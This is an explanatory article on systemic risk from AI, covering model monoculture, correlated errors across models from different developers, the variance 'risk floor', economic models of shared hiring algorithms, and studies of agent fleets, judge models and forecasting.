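# Systemic risks built into AI technology, and whether current model designs make them unavoidable

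## What counts as a systemic risk that comes from the technology itself?

Systemic risk in artificial intelligence (AI) is the risk that faults in AI systems impair a whole market, public service or other system that people depend on, rather than just one part of it. AI products that look separate often have much in common. A bank's chatbot, a law firm's search tool and a hospital's note-taker may all run on one company's model, and rival companies' models tend to share a type of network, much of their training data and most of their training methods. Some researchers treat the resulting danger as a property of the models, while others attribute it to how firms and governments use them.

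### How developers build a model

A neural network is a program made up of many simple processing units arranged in layers. Each connection between units has a number, called its weight, that sets how strongly one unit's output affects the next. Training software sets the weights, rather than a person writing them by hand. It repeatedly runs examples through the network, measures the error and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce it.

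Most leading general-purpose models now use one type of network, the transformer, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts. Software first cuts text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. The transformer's characteristic component, attention, then computes how much each token should count in the processing of the others, so that "bank" is represented differently near "river" than near "loan". A language model outputs a probability for every possible next token. The software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. Engineers call the network's structure its architecture, as distinct from the data and methods used to train it.

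Training has two main stages. In pre-training, developers run billions or trillions of examples through the network over weeks or months. A language model mostly learns to predict the next token, which gives it broad knowledge but no consistent way of answering. In post-training, developers shape how it answers by training it further on chosen examples and rewarding answers that people or other AI models rate highly, or that a program can check, as in mathematics. The training pipeline is the whole sequence, from data collection to the last round of post-training.

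A foundation model is a large model, trained on broad data, that many applications reuse as their basis. *Picking on the Same Person* (2022) points out that such a model takes so many resources to build that developers can recover them only through repeated use. Building a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Users receive the model as part of a larger system. GPT-5 is a model, whereas ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat interface, content processing and web access. A company can change these added components without changing the models' weights.

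### Systemic risk, from banks to AI

After the financial crisis that began in 2007, the International Monetary Fund, the Bank for International Settlements and the Financial Stability Board defined systemic risk for the G20 governments. Their *Guidance to Assess the Systemic Importance of Financial Institutions, Markets and Instruments* (2009) defines it as the risk of a disruption to financial services that is caused by an impairment of all or part of the financial system and could seriously harm the real economy, meaning production, jobs and spending outside finance. Under this definition, even a severe collapse in asset prices that makes households poorer and cuts their spending is not a systemic event unless it also weakens the banks and they cut back their lending.

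The guidance also gives three criteria for judging how much an institution matters to the system: its size, whether others could provide the same service if it failed, and how closely it is connected to the rest. Small institutions can still matter as a group if they fall into distress at the same time, an exception to the size criterion that bears directly on AI.

Banks that owe each other nothing can still fail together if they all face the same wave of mortgage defaults. *Artificial intelligence and systemic risk* (Cecchetti, Lumsdaine and colleagues, 2025), a report by scientific advisers to the EU's financial-stability watchdog, calls this common exposure without interconnectedness. It distinguishes this from common exposure with interconnectedness, where one bank's default passes losses on to its creditors. The report compares the unconnected case to a biological system that lacks diversity,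 which one change in climate can destroy. A monoculture in AI, a population of systems that rely on the same model or component, has the same weakness, so all the systems can go wrong without any message passing between them.

Correlated failure, in which several systems fail on the same cases more often than they would if their failures were independent, is one ingredient of systemic risk. It is a severe one only where the wider system has nothing to fall back on. Software that misreads scans at one hospital for a year may cause deaths, but the region's health service keeps working if other hospitals can take its patients. Even when the same error occurs in many places, it may stay local. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) observes that this depends on how the deployments interact and which safeguards still work.

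Some writers on AI use "systemic risk" more broadly. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* applies it to any risk that results from widespread deployment, including job losses and the erosion of human autonomy, and the EU's AI Act ties it to large-scale harm from the most capable general-purpose models. Large-scale job losses could happen even if every AI system worked exactly as its makers intended. The sense taken from finance is narrower and focuses on impairment.

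### Three layers and a test

A risk of this kind can arise in a model's design, training pipeline or deployment. Design covers the architecture, the network's size and the basic form of its task, such as producing text one token at a time. The pipeline covers the data and everything developers do with it. Deployment covers decisions about where people use the finished model, what they connect it to, what they allow it to do and who checks it.

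Many accounts combine causes from several layers in a few lines. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), for instance, traces shared failures among AI agents (systems that pursue goals with little supervision) to the small number of models likely to power them. It adds that overlapping training data and training on text generated by other models could make the problem worse. Reliance on a few models is a matter of deployment, though the cost of building alternatives strongly encourages it. Overlapping data and machine-generated text belong to the training pipeline, so addressing one of these three causes won't necessarily address the others.

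Two tests help show which layer contributed to a failure. The first replaces the model but keeps the deployment the same, including its users, permissions and checks. If the failure disappears, something in the original model contributed to it. The second keeps the same model, with the same weights, and changes the deployment. If the failure disappears, the deployment contributed to it. To separate the effects of design from those of the pipeline, developers can train a different architecture on the same data, or the same architecture on different data.

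Often either swap removes the risk. In those cases no single layer is the source, and the practical choice depends on which change is cheaper and more reliable. The test also depends on the replacement. If a substitute model has the same fault, the risk remains, which shows only that the two models share the fault. Outsiders can rarely separate the effects of design from those of data in the largest models, because training a new one is so expensive and developers disclose little about their data.

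### Twenty hospitals

Suppose twenty hospitals in one region use AI software to sort emergency patients by urgency. Some older people have heart attacks that cause tiredness and nausea but no chest pain, and the software wrongly ranks them as able to wait.

In one version of the story, all twenty hospitals run the same model, and its ranking decides the queue. Every hospital then makes the same mistake about the same patients, and a family that drives to the next town for a second opinion gets the same answer. The missed patients come back sicker and need the same intensive care beds as patients missed at other hospitals. If only one hospital had bought the model, the other nineteen could have absorbed much of the harm. The blind spot is in the model, but it appears in twenty places at once because of a deployment choice: every hospital bought the same product.

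Now the regional health authority, worried about dependence on one supplier, tells each of the twenty hospitals to buy its model from a different company. However, all the companies trained their models on records from the same few archives, where such patients were rare or misdiagnosed. The change in deployment doesn't help the patients, because the hospitals' shared problem now comes from the training pipeline. Replacing the twenty models with ones trained on better records would fix it. If the companies had used unrelated records and the blind spot had still appeared, because networks of that architecture handle such cases badly, the design would need to change.

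In the remaining version, the hospitals again share one model, but a nurse must confirm each ranking before it takes effect. The weights are the same as in the original story, so only the deployment has changed. The model still misranks the same patients, but an error harms a patient only when the nurse also misses it.

A nurse's check reduces the shared risk to the extent that the nurse's mistakes differ from the model's. People tend to trust AI output without enough scrutiny, which is known as automation bias. Cecchetti and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Klingbeil and co-authors in which participants who knew that advice came from an AI followed it even when it contradicted the information in front of them and went against their own interests. A nurse with a full waiting room may confirm all of the model's output, which leaves the region relying on one model with no check. Even a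 careful nurse can make the same mistake as the model, because heart attacks without chest pain can mislead people too.

### Published lists mix the layers

Much of the literature does not sort risks this way. *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Gutierrez and colleagues, 2024) reviews 86 documents, selected from 1,781 found in three academic databases. It identifies 13 categories of systemic risk, including discrimination, security and loss of control, and 50 sources that contribute to them. It lists the sources alphabetically, so "Incomplete or biased training data" comes right after "Human choice of overreliance in critical sectors". The table sorts some of the 50 sources by which layer would have to change.

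| Layer | Entries in the list by Uuk and colleagues |
|---|---|
| Design | Opaque AI networks; Model design enabling power-seeking |
| Training pipeline | Incomplete or biased training data |
| Design or pipeline (the entry does not settle which) | Limitations in adversarial robustness; Lack of ability to generate accurate information |
| Deployment | Algorithmic monoculture; Centralized platforms deployed at scale; Limited human oversight in decisions |
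| None of the three | Geopolitical competition for superiority; Resistance to international law |

The number of entries in Uuk and colleagues' taxonomy doesn't show where most of the risk lies, because closely related facts have separate entries, such as "Algorithmic monoculture", "Centralized platforms deployed at scale" and "Dependency on providers". The taxonomy records the sources of risk that academics have discussed. Uuk and colleagues present it as a first version, based on a rapid review, and take no view on how plausible any source is. They also note that the sources are of many different kinds. Cecchetti and colleagues' list of eleven existing features of AI that can feed systemic risk in finance is similarly mixed. It includes hallucinations (plausible but false output), the concentration of providers and the untested legal status of AI.

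### What "inherent" can mean

Knowing which layer a risk comes from does not show whether it can be removed. Writers usually address that question with the word "inherent", which they use in several senses. Cecchetti and colleagues state that the sources of systemic risk they identify "are not inherent to AI" but stem from corporate and societal choices about deployment. Yet they list model uniformity among the features of AI, and they describe AI as "inherently backward looking" because it relies on past data. *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (2023) finds an "inherent tendency" towards market concentration. That is a claim about markets, and the paper calls for regulators to step in, which implies that the tendency can be countered. In the chapter on scale in *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), Creel, Card and colleagues warn that a bias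 "intrinsic" to a foundation model could spread as a faulty part does through many makes of car. They use "intrinsic" to describe where the fault is, which leaves open whether its spread can be prevented, and they also write that "Homogenization is not inevitable".

Three grades keep these claims apart.

- *Unavoidable in principle*: a proof shows that the risk follows from stated assumptions about the design. The proof holds only as far as its assumptions do, and a design that breaks one of them may escape it.
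- *Persistent in practice*: researchers find the risk in all or nearly all current models, but nobody has proved that it must be there. Repeated failure to remove it is evidence of difficulty, and a new method could still succeed.
- *Avoidable by choice*: a known change in design, training or deployment would remove the risk, at some cost. If nobody is willing to pay, the risk stays, but for economic or political reasons.

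A risk's layer does not determine its grade. A weakness in the design is avoidable by choice if another architecture lacks it and does the job acceptably, and a weakness in deployment can persist for years if, for example, every hospital is short of nurses. Of the risks in the report by Cecchetti and colleagues, uniformity from institutions choosing the same model is avoidable by choice, at least where good alternatives exist, whereas dependence on past data looks at least persistent in practice.

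The grade also depends on how narrowly the risk is described. The hospitals' blind spot about heart attacks without chest pain is avoidable by choice, since collecting better records would fix it. It is a much stronger claim that every model trained on past records will have some blind spot, or that models from different companies will have the same one. Calling either of these risks unavoidable requires a proof, and calling it persistent requires measurements across many models.

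## Why can a shared component make many systems fail together?

Suppose ten AI systems each get 1% of cases wrong. If their failures are independent, meaning that an error by one doesn't change the chance of an error by another, the chance that all ten fail on the same case is 0.01 to the tenth power, or 1 in 100 billion billion. If every error comes from one flaw in a component that all ten share, the chance that they all fail together is 1 in 100.

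In both situations, the ten systems give 10,000 answers over 1,000 cases, and about 100 of those answers are wrong. If the systems fail independently, the errors fall on about 96 different cases, and on most of those the other nine systems are right. With a shared flaw, the errors fall on just ten cases, and all ten systems get each of those cases wrong. Testing each system separately would not reveal the difference, because each would score 99% either way.

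If a shared flaw causes only a tenth of each system's errors, all ten systems fail together on 0.1% of cases, 100 million billion times as often as they would if their errors were independent. Full independence is also hard to achieve. In a 1986 experiment, Knight and Leveson found that separately written programs can fail on the same inputs.

### The risk floor

Many systems produce estimates with errors of varying size, rather than answers that are either right or wrong. Suppose N systems each predict how many emergency patients will arrive tomorrow, and someone averages their predictions. Each system's error is its prediction minus the true number, and these errors average zero over many days. The variance of one system's error, σ², is the average of its squared error. The correlation between any two systems' errors, ρ, runs here from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical).

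To find the variance of the average error, add up every system's variance and every pair's covariance, then divide by N². There are N variances of σ² each. There are N(N − 1) ordered pairs of different systems, and each pair contributes a covariance of ρσ². This gives:

Variance of the average error = [Nσ² + N(N − 1)ρσ²] / N² = (1 − ρ)σ²/N + ρσ²

The formula is much older than AI. *Neural Diversity Regularizes Hallucinations in Language Models* (2025) credits it to Harry Markowitz, the economist who in 1952 worked out how far investors can reduce risk by holding many assets. The first term shrinks as N grows. The second term, ρσ², does not contain N at all. It is the risk floor, the part of the average error that remains however many similar systems people combine. With σ² = 1, the formula gives these values:

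| Number of systems | Variance if errors are independent (ρ = 0) | Variance if ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.55 |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.5005 |

When systems' errors have a correlation of 0.5, a thousand systems do no better than two independent ones, and going from ten systems to a thousand removes almost no further error. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) reports even higher correlations between small models' errors on rough numerical estimates, with an average of 0.827, or 0.64 to 0.67 on measures less sensitive to extreme items.

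Taking a majority vote among models doesn't eliminate errors that have a shared cause. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) gives the error rate that remains when an unlimited number of models vote and a common factor influences all their errors. If each model is wrong on 20% of cases and the correlation produced by that factor is 0.5, the majority is still wrong on about 12%. If the errors were independent, a large enough vote would almost always be right.

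The formula also applies to the twenty hospitals described earlier, even though they don't average their software's answers, because the total error in a region is the average error multiplied by the number of hospitals. When errors are correlated, the hospitals run into trouble at the same time and can't relieve one another.

The derivation assumes that all the systems have the same variance and that every pair has the same correlation. The second assumption matters little, because the average correlation across pairs can stand in for ρ, as *Hear Both Sides* (2026) notes when it derives the formula for language models that debate one another. The assumption that errors average out to zero matters more. If every system predicts 20 patients too few every day, that constant error adds nothing to the variance, and averaging the predictions doesn't reduce the error.

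In the formula, agreement is also harmful only when the shared response is wrong, because ρ measures correlation between errors, not answers. Two perfect calculators always agree, but their σ² is zero, so their risk floor is zero too. AI systems may often agree just because they are all usually right.

The floor is unavoidable in principle for any ρ above zero. But the algebra doesn't fix the value of ρ, and buyers or developers can lower ρ if they find systems whose errors are less similar.

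### Why firms share a tool that makes both worse off

A shared tool can also do harm even when it works correctly. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021), Kleinberg and Raghavan showed that two firms can make worse hires after both adopt a tool that is more accurate than their own judgement.

In their model, two firms each want to hire one person from the same pool. A candidate is worth the same to both firms, but neither knows how much. Each firm can have its own human evaluator rank the candidates or use an algorithm's ranking. Both methods make random mistakes, but the algorithm makes fewer. The two human evaluators err independently, whereas the algorithm's vendor gives every customer the same ranking. The firms then hire in random order, each taking the highest-ranked person on its list who is still available, and candidates accept any offer.

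The result depends on two further conditions. When two independent rankings of equal accuracy put different people first, the top candidate on either list must be better, on average, than the second candidate on that list. The firm that hires second must also do better, on average, if the first firm used a less accurate ranking, since that firm is then more likely to leave a good candidate behind.

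The argument starts with an algorithm exactly as accurate as a human evaluator. If both firms use it, the firm that hires second has to take the second name on the shared list. If that firm uses a human evaluator instead, its own first choice will sometimes still be free, and by the first condition that person is better on average than its second choice. So at equal accuracy, a firm whose rival uses the algorithm should keep its human evaluator.

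If the algorithm were almost perfect, a firm would want it even if its rival had it too. So as the algorithm improves, it reaches a level of accuracy at which a firm whose rival uses it does equally well with the algorithm or a human evaluator. At that level, two firms that share the algorithm each do only as well as a firm that keeps its human evaluator while its rival uses the algorithm. By the second condition, that firm would do better if its rival also used a human evaluator. Both firms would therefore do better if neither used the algorithm. If the algorithm improves very slightly beyond this level, each firm strictly prefers to use it whatever the other does, yet they are both worse off than if neither did.

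An example with three candidates, worth 100, 50 and 0, shows what each firm faces. Suppose the rankings follow the Mallows model, a standard model in which a ranking is less likely the more pairs of candidates it puts in the wrong order. A human evaluator puts the best candidate first 57.1% of the time and the algorithm does so 59.8% of the time. Working through the possible rankings gives the average value of the person a firm hires:

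| | Rival uses its own evaluator | Rival uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses its own evaluator | 62.1 | 61.4 |
| Firm uses the algorithm | 63.8 | 61.8 |

A firm does better with the algorithm whatever its rival does. But when both firms use it, each gets 61.8, down from 62.1 before. A firm that goes back to using only its evaluator drops to 61.4, so neither has a reason to switch back. Each firm ignores the loss its choice imposes on the other. Kleinberg and Raghavan compare this to Braess's paradox, in which a new road can slow down every driver because each takes the route that is quickest for them.

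In this example, the trap arises only if the algorithm puts the best candidate first between about 59.3% and 60.5% of the time. Below that range, a firm whose rival uses the algorithm does better by keeping its own evaluator, and above it, both firms gain from sharing the algorithm.

The losses in Kleinberg and Raghavan's examples are also small. Welfare, which they measure as the total value of the people hired, falls by about 4% in one example with two firms. In another with three firms, each firm's result falls from about 0.552 to 0.551. Under another standard model of ranking errors, sharing a ranking does no harm, and firms should use the most accurate one available.

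The 2021 paper, which Jon Kleinberg co-wrote, left open how large the loss could become. In *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026), Robert Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos proved that, for any number of firms and sources of advice, firms acting in their own interest achieve at least half of the best possible welfare. The proof assumes that no candidate has negative value, so it doesn't cover workers who cost a firm more than they produce. It also assumes that a ranking is more likely to put any two candidates in the right order than the wrong one. A tool with a systematic bias can violate that assumption, and if the violation is severe enough, the possible loss has no limit.

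A slightly worse hire at two firms is not a systemic event, since the labour market keeps working. The more important lesson is that firms can rationally converge on one tool, forming a monoculture, even when they would all do better without it. A flaw in that tool then reaches all of them. Kleinberg and Raghavan add that the loss may be hard to notice, because no sudden failure draws attention to it.

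### When sharing one algorithm helps applicants

The two-firm model doesn't include applicants' preferences, so it can't show whether they gain or lose. In *Monoculture in Matching Markets* (2023), Peng and Garg modelled a market with many firms and applicants, where applicants also have preferences among firms. Each firm has a fixed number of places, and there are fewer places in total than applicants. Firms estimate each applicant's true value with some random error. Under monoculture, all firms use the same estimate, while under polyculture, each firm makes its own independent estimate.

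Each firm makes an offer to everyone whose estimated value is above a cutoff, and applicants choose their favourite offer. Under polyculture an applicant has many chances to get an offer, because one generous estimate is enough. The cutoff must therefore be higher, or firms would have more takers than places. Under monoculture an applicant has the same score at every firm, so anyone above the cutoff gets an offer from every firm and takes the job they like best. The same number of people find work in both cases, but under monoculture everyone who is hired gets their first choice, so in that sense applicants are better off on average.

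Firms do worse under monoculture in the two-firm model, and the effect is stronger with many firms. When enough firms evaluate applicants independently, a strong applicant's best score almost always beats a weaker applicant's best score, so together the firms hire nearly all the strongest applicants. This holds even if each firm's estimate is much less accurate than the shared algorithm, provided extremely large errors are rare enough. Under monoculture, adding more firms doesn't improve the selection, because they all make the same mistakes.

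Some applicants also lose, even though applicants gain on average. A strong applicant whom the shared algorithm underrates may get no job, but would almost certainly have got one from independent evaluators. Some applicants must choose between a better chance of their favourite job and a better chance of any job, and their preference depends on how much risk they will accept. On the other hand, monoculture removes the advantage of people who can send many applications, because each person's applications all receive the same score.

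The two papers reach different conclusions about monoculture mainly because Kleinberg and Raghavan count only the value that firms receive, while Peng and Garg also count whether applicants get the jobs they want. Two other assumptions help to produce the benefit of monoculture. One is that the shared and independent estimates are equally noisy. If independent evaluators made no mistakes, the best applicants could do better under polyculture. The other is that the number of places is fixed, so when the algorithm wrongly rejects one person, somebody else gets the job.

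Many uses of AI don't involve a fixed number of openings. If every lender in a country uses one credit model that wrongly rejects a group of sound borrowers, the loans they would have received need not go to anyone else, so the total number of people denied credit can rise. Similarly, a hospital that misses one patient's heart attack doesn't save another patient by doing so. Peng and Garg acknowledge that their result applies only where the number of opportunities is constant, and they don't address how a shared algorithm can spread racial or economic bias. Their paper is a good reason not to assume that monoculture harms everyone in a job market, but it gives little reassurance about failures in credit or medicine.

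### Fleets of agents that run on one model

AI agents can act directly on a shared mistake, for example by moving money or changing records. In *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (2026), Nagaraj and Lee extend the argument to many agents that run on the same foundation model. Both work in the Federal Reserve System, but the paper is preliminary and gives only their own views.

They split the harm from each agent into two parts. One comes from mishaps that are independent of those at other agents. The other comes from a common shock, such as a bad model update or an attack that works on every copy of the model. They then calculate expected shortfall, the average loss in a chosen share of the worst outcomes, such as the worst 1%.

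For example, suppose a common shock happens in 0.1% of periods and costs $1,000 per agent, while separate mishaps cost an average of $10 per agent in each period. The expected loss is $11 per agent. In a very large fleet, the separate mishaps average out to almost $10 per agent in every period, so without the common shock even the worst periods would cost about that much. With the shock, a tenth of the worst 1% of periods include a $1,000 loss, which raises the average loss across that 1% to about $110 per agent. Adding more agents doesn't bring it below that. Nagaraj and Lee prove that this kind of floor exists whenever the common shock has any chance of happening.

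They also simulated a customer-service fleet to calculate how many dollars of protection each agent would need against severe but recoverable financial losses. A single agent needed $2,245. In a fleet of 256 independent agents, each needed $153, but when all 256 ran on one model, each needed $782, about five times as much. Nagaraj and Lee chose plausible inputs to illustrate the mechanism and did not calibrate them to any real deployment or market, so the fivefold gap is not an estimate of the risk in an actual fleet. The theorem also assumes that a common shock exists, so how often one model's faults strike all its agents at once still has to be measured.

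A deliberate attack can make a large fleet of agents that share a model riskier than a small one. If an attacker can use one weakness in the model against every agent, finding it takes the same effort whatever the size of the fleet, but the reward grows with the number of agents.

Failures can also spread from agent to agent. In the paper's model of contagion, the size of an outbreak depends on how many other agents each compromised agent compromises on average. If each agent is connected to 20 others and has a 4% chance of passing the fault to each one, that average is 0.8 and outbreaks stay small. At 6% it is 1.2, and an outbreak can spread to a large part of the fleet. Cutting connections can bring that average back below one, and so can using different models if the same attack doesn't work on all of them.

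Replacing the shared model would not remove every common risk. Nagaraj and Lee show that agents built on different models can also fail together if they follow one another more closely under stress. For example, if trading agents from many developers start copying each other's sales when prices fall, they behave like a single system even though they share no component or flaw. Buying from more suppliers doesn't address this risk, which comes from how the agents interact.

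## Do models from different developers make the same mistakes?

Buying from several suppliers lowers the risk floor only if their models make different mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Garg and colleagues tested this on more than 350 models. Most of their data come from two public leaderboards, on which many models answer the same multiple-choice exam questions. Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, runs one, and Stanford University runs the other, HELM.

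To exclude agreement on correct answers, Kim and colleagues looked only at questions that both models in a pair got wrong and counted how often the two chose the same wrong option.

| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer when both erred | Expected from random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032, most with ten options | 42% | 12.7% |
| HELM | 71 | 14,042, with four options | 60% | 33% |

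Every pair on Hugging Face and 97.5% of pairs on HELM agreed more often than random guessing would produce.

The table doesn't show how often two models miss the same question, but other averages in the paper imply the rate. On HELM, a typical model misses about 29% of questions. Two such models from different companies both miss about 16% of questions and give the same wrong answer on about 10%. If their errors were independent, they would both miss about 8%, and if they also chose wrong answers at random, they would give the same one on fewer than 3%.

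### Which models agree most

Kim and colleagues then used regression to estimate how much each characteristic of a pair of models adds to the pair's agreement when the other characteristics stay the same. On Hugging Face, sharing a developer added 6.6 percentage points and sharing an architecture added 7.6. On HELM, sharing a developer added only 2.2 points, and the researchers couldn't estimate the effect of architecture because many of the developers keep it secret.

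More accurate models agreed more often, and the effect was larger on HELM than on Hugging Face. On HELM, the regression predicts 60% agreement for two models of average accuracy from different companies. The prediction rises to 74% if both are one standard deviation (a typical distance from the average) more accurate, and falls to 52% if both are one less accurate. On Hugging Face, the same increase in accuracy raises agreement only from about 40% to 45%. A concurrent study by Goel and co-authors also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes. The HELM models, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are several generations older than today's leading systems, so these data can't show whether the pattern has continued.

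The result for architecture is weaker than it looks because the 7.6 points mix the effect of a common design with that of common weights. In the Hugging Face data, "architecture" is the name of the software class that loads the model, such as "LlamaForCausalLM". Dozens of the models under the Qwen label are Alibaba's Qwen models that hobbyists and small firms trained further or merged, so they inherit many of the original weights. The Llama label also covers models that DeepSeek and the developers of Falcon trained themselves. Almost all the models are transformers, so we can learn little from the comparison about whether a different type of network would make different mistakes.

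Some pairs of models agreed far more than one would expect from different developers. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3 each missed about 22% of the HELM questions, and they gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions they missed. Kim and colleagues know of no publicly stated connection between the two. A buyer who chose both models for diversity would have gained almost none.

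### Wrong answer keys and tempting options

These measurements assume that the answer key is right. Suppose a test has 1,000 four-option questions and the key is wrong on 30 of them. Two strong models answer all 30 correctly, so these count as 30 shared errors. Suppose both models also get another 60 questions wrong, choosing among the wrong options at random, and pick the same option on 20. Their measured agreement is 50 out of 90, or 56%, even though their real errors match no more often than chance would predict.

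Faulty answer keys distort measured agreement less for weak models. If two weak models both make real errors on 300 questions and give the same wrong answer by chance on 100 of them, even 30 faulty keys can raise their measured agreement only from 33% to 39%. Faulty keys could therefore produce some of the link between accuracy and agreement, a possibility Kim and colleagues didn't test.

The chance figures also hold only if all the wrong options are equally attractive, but exam writers often include one that looks right. If 70% of those who err choose one wrong option, 20% choose another and 10% choose the last, two people who err independently will choose the same one 54% of the time. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that some wrong answers may be closer to correct and that more accurate models may prefer them. They don't report how often two students who both miss a question choose the same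 wrong option, which would be the natural comparison.

These two explanations have different consequences for risk. When models agree on an answer that is marked wrong only because of a faulty answer key, they have not made a mistake. When they all choose a tempting wrong option, the mistake is real, and using a second supplier does not protect against it. If people choose the same wrong option, however, the problem is the question rather than anything peculiar to AI.

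Faulty answer keys and tempting wrong options affect every pair of models that takes the same test, so neither accounts well for why two models from one developer agree more than two equally accurate models from different developers. This extra agreement within a developer is the most secure part of the finding, but it is small compared with the agreement that almost all pairs show.

### Models that mark and models that hire

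Developers often use one model to mark another's answers, because human marking is slow. When both models make the same mistake, the judge model marks a wrong answer as correct. Suppose the judge answers 80 of 100 questions correctly, and a weaker model gets 60 of those 80 right and the other 40 questions wrong. If the two models give the same wrong answer to 12 of the 20 questions they both miss, the judge marks those 12 as correct, and the weaker model scores 72 instead of 60.

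Kim and colleagues found this pattern when they used leading models from several companies as judges. The judges inflated the scores of models less accurate than themselves, and in some cases did so most for models from the same company. They also underrated more accurate models, because a judge can't credit a right answer to a question it gets wrong itself. To correct for this, Kim and colleagues suggest checking each combination of judge and model against verified answers.

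They also simulated a job market. Twenty models from five companies scored 60 résumés against each of 30 job descriptions. In each simulated market, all the firms advertised the same job and interviewed the top quarter of applicants. When 20 firms each used a randomly selected model, about 20% of applicants got no interview. That share would be 75% if every firm used the same model, and about 0.3% if the 20 firms chose applicants at random.

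Kim and colleagues note that some of those applicants may have been unsuitable, and the study's design makes this likely. The résumés come in equal numbers from three fields (general IT, web development, and consulting and finance), so 40 of the 60 applicants for any job come from outside its field. Twenty competent human recruiters might also reject many of them. The 20% figure shows that the models' rankings overlap heavily, but not that a fifth of applicants were unfairly rejected.

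In a second simulation, 30 firms each had one opening, and the results matched the predictions of Peng and Garg, who also co-wrote this paper. When all firms shared one model, applicants who found work got jobs they had ranked higher. With a shared model, however, sending 30 applications instead of one made an applicant only about twice as likely to find work, compared with seven times as likely when firms chose at random.

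Of the arrangements that used AI, a single shared model gave the firms the worst results. They did best when they drew on each developer's latest model, even though these models made more similar errors than models picked at random. The newer models' accuracy helped the firms more than the extra diversity would have.

### Forecasts of real events

Forecasting questions avoid the problem of faulty answer keys, because the event determines the answer. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro to estimate the probability of "yes" for 568 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, a forecasting website. The outcomes were already known, so each model's error could be calculated as its forecast minus the outcome (1 for "yes", 0 for "no"). The correlation between errors was 0.82 for GPT-4o and Claude, 0.75 for GPT-4o and Gemini, and 0.74 for Claude and Gemini.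 Spiro concludes that the three models act as "a single oracle with noise".

However, this calculation subtracts the same outcome from every forecast, which makes errors correlate even when the forecasts have nothing in common. Suppose two people each pick a random number between 0 and 1 for every question, and half the questions turn out "yes". The outcome has a variance of 1/4 and each person's forecasts have a variance of 1/12, so the correlation between their errors is:

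(1/4) / (1/4 + 1/12) = 0.75

Two people guessing blindly would thus score about the same as the three models, whose correlation averaged 0.77. The models' forecasts were better than blind guesses, but the example shows that a correlation of this size is not enough to establish a shared flaw, because an event that nobody could foresee counts as an error for every forecaster. The risk floor remains, but part of it comes from unpredictable events rather than from the models.

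Spiro compares the models' correlations with a range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters, taken from a 2014 study by Mannes and co-authors. It would have been fairer to calculate the correlations between individual Metaculus users on the same 568 questions. Kim and colleagues' résumé analysis has a similar weakness. Kim and colleagues subtracted the same human score from each model's score, so any mistake by the human scorer appears as an error that all the models share. They found a correlation of about 0.65 between typical models from different companies.

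All three models overestimated the chance of "yes" on average, by 12 percentage points for GPT-4o, 7 for Claude and 14 for Gemini. This is better evidence of a shared fault, because unpredictable events would not normally push errors in one direction across hundreds of questions.

The models' training data may also have included some of the outcomes, since Spiro collected the forecasts in 2025 and some questions had closed as early as 2019. Spiro flagged 154 questions on which all three models assigned an extremely high probability to the correct outcome. Without them, the average correlation rose slightly, to 0.78. This filter misses questions whose outcomes were in the training data of only one or two models, but such questions would tend to make the models' errors differ.

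Leakage is more likely to have made the models look accurate. The Brier score is the average squared error of a probability forecast, so lower is better, and a forecaster who always answers 50% scores 0.25. On the 414 questions that remained after filtering, the models scored between 0.21 and 0.25, compared with 0.10 for the combined forecast of Metaculus users. The filter makes the models look somewhat weaker than they are, because it removes only questions they got right.

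A bias that several models share would do more damage if people adopted it. Spiro looked for signs of this in 179 forecasting questions that were open both before and after the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022. The users' combined forecast moved towards the models' forecasts, but it also moved towards the true outcome. Once Spiro allowed for that, the models' remaining influence was too small to distinguish from zero.

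This result provides little evidence about people in general. The study had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size it estimated. Metaculus users are unusually skilled, and Spiro took the second measurement soon after 1 February 2023, when few of them had used a chatbot for long. Spiro also represented AI influence with forecasts from later models, which nobody could have consulted at the time.

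Spiro also compared biases across five subject areas. Before ChatGPT, people and models tended to overestimate the same subjects (correlation 0.87), which would fit the idea that models absorb human biases from their training text. Afterwards the correlation was −0.28. With only five subjects, both figures could easily be due to chance.

### Similar answers when none is wrong

Many requests to a chatbot have no single correct answer. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave 100 such requests, drawn from real conversations, to more than 70 models and analysed 25 of those models in detail. Each model answered each request 50 times. The researchers then used software to turn every answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. Identical texts have a similarity of 1.

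Jiang and colleagues found that the average similarity between two models' answers ranged from 0.71 to 0.82, depending on the pair. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o, from developers in China and the United States, scored 0.81. Both produced the phrase "with bold, eye-catching" when asked to describe a range of iPhone cases. The researchers also picked out the 50 most similar answers to each request, which came from about eight different models on average.

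For comparison, answers to unrelated requests have a similarity of 0.1 to 0.2. Part of the difference arises because two answers to the same request share a topic, a language and usually a format, whoever writes them. Jiang and colleagues describe the unrelated pairs as a reference for the scale, not as a matched baseline.

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, made a stricter comparison by pairing answers to the same request that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. The median similarity of these pairs was 0.70 to 0.72. The least similar models in Jiang and colleagues' study therefore score about as high as answers with different ideas, and the most similar score about 0.1 higher. This comparison is rough because the two analyses cover different sets of requests and models.

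The figure of eight models is also hard to interpret. If each model's answers were unlike every other model's, the 50 most similar answers would all come from one model. If it made no difference which model wrote an answer, they would come from about 22 models. Nobody has run the same test on 25 independent human writers.

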